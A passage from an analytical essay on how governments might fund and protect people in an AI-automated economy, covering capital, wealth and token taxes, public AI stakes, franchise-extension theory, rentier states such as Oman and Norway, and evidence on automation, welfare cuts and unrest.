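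The main defence is a global minimum tax of 15% on multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million, which dozens of countries have applied since 2024. In this example it would raise the tax on the licence fee from 4.5 to 13.5. The group would still save 9 by shifting its profits, and the country where it has its customers would still collect only 2.5. The minimum also became weaker in January 2026, when the countries that negotiated it agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the rules that let other countries collect a shortfall. Each country can still charge these groups the minimum on profits they declare there, but the low-tax country then keeps the extra money.

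Countries still collect corporate tax despite competing to attract companies. *OECD Says Corporate Tax Rates Stayed Flat At 21.2% In 2025* (Pinner, 2026) reports that the average rate held steady for a third year, and ABC Color's summary describes this as the end of a two-decade decline. Average revenue from the tax rose from 2.1% of GDP in 1965 to 3.8% in 2023, according to the OECD. But labour taxes bring in roughly 16% of GDP, so corporate tax would have to raise about five times as much as it does now to replace them all.

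Some things an AI economy needs can't move. Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing the rents from land, radio spectrum, orbital slots and mineral deposits. A rent is income above what it takes to get someone to supply the thing. If a site with cheap power earns a data centre 30 more than the next best site anywhere, the government can take 25 and the data centre will stay. Rent is hard to tell from the reward for risk, though. A laboratory that makes ten times its investment may seem to be collecting a rent, but if nine others made the same bet and lost everything, investors as a group only broke even.

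### Taxing AI capital directly

Korinek and Lockwood describe an economy dominated by artificial general intelligence, in which AI systems, or a few owners who already consume all they want, hold the capital and reinvest nearly everything. Consumption taxes fail altogether in such an economy. People receive only what the government collects, so it has to tax the capital itself and decide how much of the growing stock to take each year.

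If the stock starts at 100 and grows by 20% before tax, a 4% tax brings in 4.8 in the first year and leaves 115.2 to grow. A 10% tax brings in 12 and leaves 108. After about 14 years, the lower tax brings in more each year than the higher one. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best rate in the simplest version of their model equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year. But the best rate in their example rises to about 11% if people are less willing to give up consumption today for more later.

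For the tax to support people, the government must also still be able to collect it and want to spend it on them. In the model, the AI entity neither hides nor moves its capital, and the government exists only to serve the human consumer. In such an extreme economy, the result depends mostly on those assumptions.

A wealth tax is the nearest existing equivalent. It applies whether or not the owner sells or spends anything, so it reaches the reinvested profits that other taxes miss. It takes a smaller share of the return when assets earn more. A 2% tax takes half the return on a bond that pays 4%, but only 8% of the return on a machine that earns 25%. Valuation is the largest source of lost revenue, since nobody knows what an unlisted AI company is worth until someone buys shares in it. Owners can also emigrate, although a government can tax them when they leave.

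### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process and by which companies bill customers. At a rate of 10%, a provider that sells $1 worth of tokens owes $0.10 to the customer's country. The advantage over a tax on profits is that the provider can't avoid the surcharge by running the model in a low-tax country. Countries without AI companies would also collect some revenue.

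Checking the number of tokens is hard because a provider could under-report them and some models produce hidden reasoning that customers never see. The proposal has cloud companies compare the provider's reports with their own records. If that fails, the provider pays a standard amount based on the average use of similar models. Auditors would inspect the model itself only as a last resort. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two methods are unsolved research problems. They also have no good answer yet for companies that run freely available models on their own machines and buy no tokens.

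The more serious weakness is that the tax would cover only final consumption. They exempt business use, as do Korinek and Lockwood, because taxing it would discourage productive investment. But AI that replaces workers is mostly used by businesses. Suppose an insurer dismisses a claims handler who earned $60,000 and paid $18,000 in tax, and spends $6,000 a year on AI instead. The insurer would owe no token tax. Even without the exemption, a 10% tax would raise only $600, and matching the lost revenue would take a rate of 300%. The exemption also undermines the claim that a token tax would remove the tax advantage of machines over workers.

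Irwin and colleagues prefer their token tax to a tax on computation because a model that becomes twice as efficient needs half the computation to produce the same number of tokens. A tax on computation would then raise half as much. But they define the token tax as a percentage of the price, so if competition makes providers pass the saving on to customers, its revenue also falls by half. A fixed charge per token would avoid this problem.

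Like the automation tax in the layoff model, a tax on business use would do more to slow layoffs, but the more it discouraged automation, the less revenue it would raise.

### Owning a share

The government could also own part of the companies. In the example with wages of 20 and capital income of 80, a public stake of about 13% of all capital would bring revenue back to 31 without changing tax rates, if firms paid out their profits. If they reinvested the money, the stake would become more valuable and the government could sell some of it. A fund of this kind also pays the most when profits rise at the expense of wages, which is the situation the government fears most, so Korinek and Lockwood recommend it as a form of insurance.

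How much a government gains from buying shares depends heavily on their price. If it borrows $100 billion at 5% to buy shares that return 8%, it makes $3 billion a year, which won't replace the income tax. To gain more, it would have to buy before investors expected the profits or pay less than the shares are worth. In *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, former US labor secretary Reich (2026) suggests a national fund that owns half of all AI shares and pays every citizen a dividend, but he doesn't explain how the fund would acquire the shares. He also suggests paying for care with wealth taxes and for a basic income with taxes on the profits of the biggest corporations. The column appears on Bernie Sanders's Senate website, but it is a list of ideas rather than a bill.

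Reich complains that the heads of AI companies have offered nothing. That is a little unfair to Anthropic, which in October 2025 published a list of options from economists that included token taxes, VATs and national funds with stakes in AI. Publishing a list commits a company to very little, and a windfall clause, in which a company promises in advance to share exceptional profits, would be firmer but still voluntary. Korinek and Lockwood disclose that Korinek holds an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though Anthropic had no input into their analysis.

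| Proposal | What it taxes or takes | Where it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption tax | What people spend | Reinvested profits, untaxed sales |
| Profits tax | Profits after deductions | Immediate deductions, profit shifting |
| Tax on rents | Income from land, spectrum and minerals | Rents that look like rewards for risk |
| Wealth tax | The value of assets each year | Unlisted companies, emigration |
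| Token tax | AI services that people buy | Business use, privately run models |
| Public stake | A share of profits and growth | Companies outside the fund, a high purchase price |

A government could combine several of these taxes. Owners pay a consumption tax when they spend their wealth and a wealth tax when they keep it, so the two together leave much less room to avoid tax than either does alone.

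### What a job is worth to the government

At the earlier tax rates of 30% on wages, 15% on profits and 10% on consumption, a worker who costs a firm 50 and spends 35 would bring the government 15 in wage tax and 3.5 in consumption tax. If the firm replaces her with AI that costs 20, its profit rises by 30, on which the government collects only 4.5. The government is then 14 worse off, even before it pays her any benefits, so it has a reason to want her employed.

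But the government could collect the same 18.5 by taxing the firm's saving of 30 at 62%, and the firm would still be better off than if it had kept her. Protecting her job would preserve the same tax but give up the saving, so a government that can tax the saving doesn't need the job for revenue.

The answer changes if AI costs 40 and the firm buys it from abroad. The firm then saves only 10, so even a 100% tax on the saving wouldn't replace the lost 18.5, and the government can't tax the supplier's income. The revenue argument for protecting jobs is strongest when AI is only slightly cheaper than people and the payment for it goes abroad. Many countries without AI companies could be in this position. They could tax imported AI services instead, but the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries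 act together, as the EU can.

Governments have no comparable reason to keep people spending. A government that gives someone 100 and taxes purchases at 10% gets back about 9, so the payment doesn't raise revenue, though the government may have good reasons to make it.

In the short run, governments that lose revenue may tax the remaining workers more. The European Commission's *Annual Report on Taxation 2026* (2026) finds that EU countries that need revenue rely more on labour taxes, which they can raise without "prohibitive political costs". Taxes took 35.1% of the cost of employing an average single worker in OECD countries in 2025, the most since 2016, according to The Irish Times. At that rate, someone who wants to take home 60 costs an employer 92. If AI can do the job for 80, the employer replaces the worker, who would have cost only 60 without the tax. Taxing labour can therefore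 shrink the wages that a government depends on for revenue.

History suggests that governments eventually find something else to tax. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, notes that modern income taxes arrived in the early twentieth century and VAT in its second half, and describes such changes as responding, "sometimes belatedly", to shifts in the economy. Those taxes still fell mostly on what ordinary people earned and bought. Taxing a small number of very wealthy owners would be simpler to administer in some ways, but those owners would have more money to spend on resisting the tax.

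Korinek and Lockwood also consider whether governments should pay people only if they work. They cite a result that this makes sense only if work has benefits that people don't take into account when deciding whether to take a job, such as social contact, daily structure or greater political stability. This argument doesn't depend on tax revenue.

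## Political stability and the state's need for its people

A government that finds something other than wages to tax still has to govern people who can vote, strike or revolt. According to the political stability reply, owners and governments will keep sharing income with ordinary people because refusing would be dangerous. This reason doesn't depend on a need for workers or customers, so in principle it could still hold under complete automation.

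### The price of peace

Suppose owners have an income of 100 and face a 20% chance of a revolt that would cost them 60% of it. Their expected loss is 12, so it is worth paying people up to 12 to prevent the revolt. If automated policing cuts the chance of revolt to 2%, the expected loss falls to 1.2, and so does the most that is worth paying.

How much owners pay depends on what people will accept. If people would stay peaceful in return for 4, owners facing the higher risk would pay it and be 8 better off, while those facing the lower risk would choose to bear the risk instead. A tenfold fall in the risk could therefore end the payments altogether.

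Policing may also be cheaper than the payments. Owners can spend 4 on payments that keep the peace, or they can buy automated police and accept the remaining expected loss of 1.2. They prefer the police if these cost less than 2.8. Cheaper surveillance can therefore lead owners to choose police over payments even if people are as angry as before.

These calculations assume that owners care only about average outcomes. Owners who find each halving of their income equally painful would pay almost 17 to avoid the higher risk and 1.8 to avoid the lower one.

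No single owner has much reason to pay. Suppose there are 100 equally rich owners, and each contribution reduces the risk in proportion to its size. An owner who pays 0.04, a hundredth of the 4, lowers everyone's expected losses by 0.12 in total but their own by only 0.0012. As with layoffs, nearly all the benefit goes to others, so somebody, usually a state with the power to tax, has to make all the owners pay.

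### Why elites gave people the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. Elites who feared revolution could have handed out money instead, but they argue that people had no reason to believe the money would continue. In their model, poor people can revolt only in years when conditions favour it, and the elite pays while the danger lasts and stops when it passes. Because poor people are the majority, the vote lets them set taxes every year.

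Suppose a poor person earns 10 a year. The elite can add at most 6, because higher taxes would drive production out of the taxed economy. A revolution would give the same person 13 a year from then on, and people value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. If q is the chance that any given year is dangerous, transfers that come only in dangerous years are worth as much as a steady income of

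$$10 + 6\,[\,1 - 0.9(1-q)\,]$$

to someone deciding in a dangerous year whether to revolt.

| Chance that a year is dangerous | Value of the transfers, as a steady income | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11.7 | Extends the vote, because people would rather revolt |
| 44% | 13.0 | Can just avoid extending the vote |
| 80% | 14.9 | Pays transfers and keeps power |

The elite responds to a frequent threat by giving people money, and to a rare one by giving them the vote. In the last row, the elite doesn't need to pay the full 6, since 3.7 in each dangerous year would be enough. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state. Bismarck introduced sickness insurance in 1883, while his government was banning socialist organisations. The example is not a perfect fit, because German men could already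 vote for the national parliament, although the chancellor answered to the emperor.

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the Gini coefficient for income in England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class also helped extend the vote, especially to women.

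Riots over machinery offer a more direct test. In 1830, English farm workers began smashing the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. The economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth found that riots were about twice as likely in parishes that had the machines. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck showed in a 2015 paper that constituencies close to the riots elected more supporters of electoral reform in 1831. Parliament passed the Reform Act the next year. The threat of unrest did extend political power, but the Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, not to the farm workers who had lost their work. The authorities hanged 19 rioters and shipped about 500 to Australia.

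### What automated policing would change

In this model, automated policing would make elites more likely to concede the vote if it made dangerous years rarer but a revolution could still succeed in one. If it made revolution hopeless in every year, elites would concede nothing. In the example, lowering what a revolution yields from 13 to just under 10 would be enough to do this, because people earn 10 without revolting.

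Mass unemployment works against this. If ordinary income fell from 10 to 3, even a revolution that yielded 9 would look attractive again. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) makes a similar point about recessions, when people have less to lose from turmoil. AI could therefore make people both more willing and less able to revolt, and the model can't establish which effect would be larger.

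In the second model, the rich can also take the vote back. A coup brings one period of turmoil but spares them taxes afterwards. If democracy costs them 20 a year in taxes, and they value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's, escaping those taxes forever is worth 200 to them. A lasting coup would then leave them better off even if it destroyed a whole year's income of 100. The temptation is greatest in very unequal societies, where voters choose high taxes. Argentina's democracy fell to coups in 1930, 1955 and 1976.

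An economy in which a few people own most of the AI would be unequal in this way. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest spreading assets through education or land reform, since voters want lower taxes when they own more. They also warn that owners who expect such a reform may back a coup to prevent it, as in Chile in 1973.

The cost of repression also affects whether elites accept democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson argue elsewhere that small concessions can look like weakness and encourage larger demands, so elites may have to choose between repression and full democracy. In their later book, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, elites choose democracy only if repression costs enough. Part of that cost has always been paying the many people who carry out the repression, and elites have also had to trust them.

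### What people's bargaining power rests on

In October 2024, American dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Their union won a 62% raise over six years and, in the contract that followed, limits on automation. The strike worked because ships couldn't be unloaded without the workers. A walkout at a fully automated terminal would cost the employer almost nothing.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states have also needed people, to staff offices, fill armies and obey most laws without coercion, and that this dependence may have protected people more than elections did. The history of taxation offers some support. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased top tax rates much more than countries that stayed out. Families who had sent sons to fight could demand that the rich contribute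 too. A government that fought with drones could more easily ignore that demand.

Police and soldiers can also refuse orders. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and East Germany's security forces did not shoot. The East German secret police employed about 90,000 people to watch a country of 16 million, one for every 180 inhabitants. Software could watch as many people with a fraction of the staff, leaving fewer people who might refuse orders because they have relatives among the protesters.

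Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate these functions because rival states will, even if they don't want to weaken their citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft, explain and enforce laws. In the worst case, a state would come to treat its people as a security risk.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, extend the argument to companies and other powerful organisations. They argue that such organisations look after people because people bring in money or can threaten their power. AI that replaces workers removes the first reason, and AI that runs the army and the bureaucracy weakens the second. They apply this to jobs people would want to keep human. Parents may insist on a human teacher, but a government that no longer profits from educated workers has less reason to fund the school.

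Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes an extreme version, which he calls a tail risk, in which economic and political elites no longer depend on the rest of the population. They would then have no incentive to support a basic income and might retreat into self-sufficient households. He also suggests that AI companies could acquire something like the power to strike. If a country's hospitals, banks and power grid all ran on one company's models, the company could threaten to switch the models off.

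All of these arguments move rather quickly from people being unnecessary to people being powerless. Pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and no military service, yet public pensions cost OECD countries about 8% of GDP on average. They receive this money partly because they vote in large numbers. Most also paid contributions for decades, and today's workers support pensions partly because they expect to draw them. A permanently unemployed population would lack these last two advantages, and if nobody had ever contributed, entitlement would have to rest on citizenship alone.

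### Governments that live on oil

Rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources or other assets rather than on taxing their people's work, are the nearest real test. Their records differ enormously. *The Intelligence Curse* reproduces a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country had slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

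Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's sultan did during a rebellion that lasted until the mid-1970s. Drago and Laine reply that such rulers could return to repression at any time, and that AI would help them detect threats early. This is a reasonable worry, but Oman kept improving its public services for decades after the rebellion ended. Omanis came to expect these services, and taking them away might have created a new threat.

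The Gulf states also complicate the claim that being needed gives people power. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up roughly nine tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they can't vote and many earn little. Citizens, whose work the economy needs much less, receive secure government jobs and free services, though they too have little say in who governs. A ruling family can't replace its citizens as easily as an employer can replace one foreign worker with another.

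### The statistical evidence on oil and democracy

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, scored democracy in 113 countries from 0 to 10, using data from 1971 to 1997. He compared the scores with each country's oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and the country's previous score. A country as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 would lose 1.5 points because of its oil.

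The effect was much larger in poor countries. A new oil field producing $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people would lower the score by 0.93 points if the average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. Exports of food and other crops didn't have the same effect. Ross points out that farming employs more people and brings governments less money. Crops are therefore a useful contrast for the argument about AI.

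He offers three explanations. Governments with oil money can buy off discontent with low taxes and generous spending, they can pay for larger security forces, and they can grow rich without the education and skilled jobs that help people organise. All three could apply to a government that lives on AI profits.

The result depends heavily on the comparison. Ross mostly compares countries with each other, and oil countries may have differed from the rest before anyone found oil. When he used fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built on this criticism in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They used data from 1800 to 2006, which let them observe countries before and after they came to depend on resources, and found no general tendency for resources to prevent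 democracy.

Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change*. They conceded that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but found a pronounced curse from about 1980. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured it. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used other statistical methods and several measures of democracy, and found no robust long-run effect on any measure.

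Oil therefore probably does more to keep dictators in power than to turn democracies into dictatorships. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the research, concludes that oil helps keep dictators in power. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study in which most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not.

### Norway and Alaska

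When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials, working courts and a critical press. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine suggest watching for when rich countries' revenue starts to resemble that of oil states, and they count Norway, which gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, among those states. But Norway is still one of the world's best-governed democracies, so the source of a country's revenue is a poor warning sign without some measure of how well its institutions work.

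Alaska also had elections and courts before its oil boom. It created a permanent fund in 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. When officials asked voters in 1999 whether the state could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, more than four in five said no. Yet in 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the governor vetoed half the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year. The dividend has continued, but the legislature and governor decide how large it is.

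Norway's and Alaska's successes are weak evidence about countries without such institutions. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, asks why Norway and Botswana prospered while others did badly, and considers causes unrelated to what rulers want, such as resource exports that raise the exchange rate and make other industries uncompetitive. In a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, one participant defended the focus on incentives by quoting the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argued that economies and institutions shape each other, which is also a fair description of Norway.

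### How far AI resembles oil

AI profits would resemble oil income. Few people would be needed to produce them, they would go to a small number of companies, and a government could tax those companies instead of most citizens. The similarity is closest for a country with weak institutions and a large AI industry, a combination that is now rare. Most leading AI companies are in the United States, a rich democracy, or China, where the ruling party already controls elections and the courts.

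Other differences make the comparison too gloomy. Oil money usually arrived in countries where most people had never paid much tax or had much political power, while voters in rich democracies would already have parties, unions, courts and savings. An AI company can also move its profits abroad, while an oil field can't be moved. This weakens the government but also makes it harder for a ruler to seize the income and live on it. Countries without AI companies may resemble oil producers before the 1970s, when foreigners kept most of the oil profits.

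AI could be worse than oil in some respects. It might replace officials and soldiers, whereas oil states typically hired more of both. Oil also runs out and its price swings, which has pushed countries such as Saudi Arabia to develop other industries and employ more of their people in them. Drago and Laine expect no such pressure from AI. Finding oil may discourage people from learning new skills, but it doesn't make their existing ones worthless, as AI could.

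### Job losses, spending cuts and unrest

People hurt economically by automation change how they vote. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in parts of the United States with more industrial robots. They estimated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton if robot use had not increased in the preceding years. Trump won each state by less than one percentage point, so a small shift would have been enough to change the result. In Western Europe, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that workers more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right.

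Cuts in public support may matter more to political stability than automation does. Thiemo Fetzer studied the British government's welfare cuts after 2010 and found that support for the UK Independence Party rose more in districts with average exposure to the cuts than in districts that were barely affected. The difference was between about 3.5 and 12 percentage points, depending on the election. He concluded that Britain might have voted to stay in the European Union if the cuts had not been made.

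Jacopo Ponticelli and Voth studied riots, demonstrations, general strikes, assassinations and attempted revolutions in Europe between 1919 and 2008. Countries had fewer than 1.5 such events a year when public spending was growing and more than three when governments cut it by 5% of GDP or more. Tax increases had little effect. Governments often cut spending during crises that cause unrest anyway, so the cuts may not explain the whole difference. Still, the government that lost most of its wage taxes in the earlier example would have to cut spending by 9% of GDP if it couldn't replace the revenue.

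These studies support the claim that neglecting people hurts governments politically, but they offer less support for the idea that neglected people respond by demanding income. The parties that gained from robots and welfare cuts campaigned mainly against immigration, trade or the European Union. In survey experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, telling Americans that automation threatened their jobs did not change their views on redistribution. Voters can also punish a government without getting anything in return. None of the voting studies covers a society in which most people have lost their jobs, and people who blame foreigners for a factory closure might react differently if AI replaced half the country's office staff.

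### What voters have obtained so far

In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. Politicians from both parties have responded to such concerns. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner proposed making companies report layoffs caused by AI. Their bill would produce better data on these layoffs, but it wouldn't pay or protect anyone who lost a job.

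Stronger protections have met more resistance. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying entirely on software to discipline or dismiss workers, but the governor vetoed it. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In July 2026, the EU decided to delay its oversight duties for high-risk systems, which also favoured the industry. On income, the national funds and AI taxes that Robert Reich and others put forward in 2026 were still only proposals.

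Companies and investors are spending heavily to influence the outcome. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from technology investors and executives. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. This spending can be a good investment. If a tax would cost AI companies $10 billion a year, lowering its chance of passing by two percentage points is worth $200 million a year to them. The owners will have more to spend on elections as their profits grow, but voters will still outnumber them.

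### Income without work or a say

Political stability is a fairly good reason to give people some income, because hungry people with nothing to lose are dangerous in almost any political system. It is a much weaker reason to give them jobs. In an experiment in Liberia, Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan offered farm training and supplies to about a thousand men, many of them former fighters. Those who took part spent less time on illegal work and showed less interest in fighting in a nearby war. The men who changed most were still waiting for a cash payment. The prospect of future income seems to have kept them peaceful, and a government could offer that without employing anyone. Regular work may calm people in other ways, such as by filling their days, but a state that only wanted calm could pay for made-up jobs.

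The payment also need not grow as fast as the economy. If owners' income rises from 100 to 1,000 and the payment needed to keep the peace rises from 4 to 12, people become three times as rich while their share falls from 4% to 1.2%. They would receive 40 only if they expected a constant share and could insist on it.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution makes people dependent on the state at the same time as the state stops needing them. A worker who offends one employer can look for another, but someone whose whole income comes from the government has no such alternative, and the government could stop paying people who protest. Shares that people own outright, or payments that a constitution guarantees, would be harder to withhold than a dividend that politicians set each year, but both still depend on the government obeying the courts.

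In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites share power because nobody believes their promises of money. If an independent fund or a binding contract made those promises credible, elites could keep the peace without giving anyone a vote. People who already have the vote would be unwise to trade it for a guaranteed income, however generous, because they may need it to enforce the guarantee.
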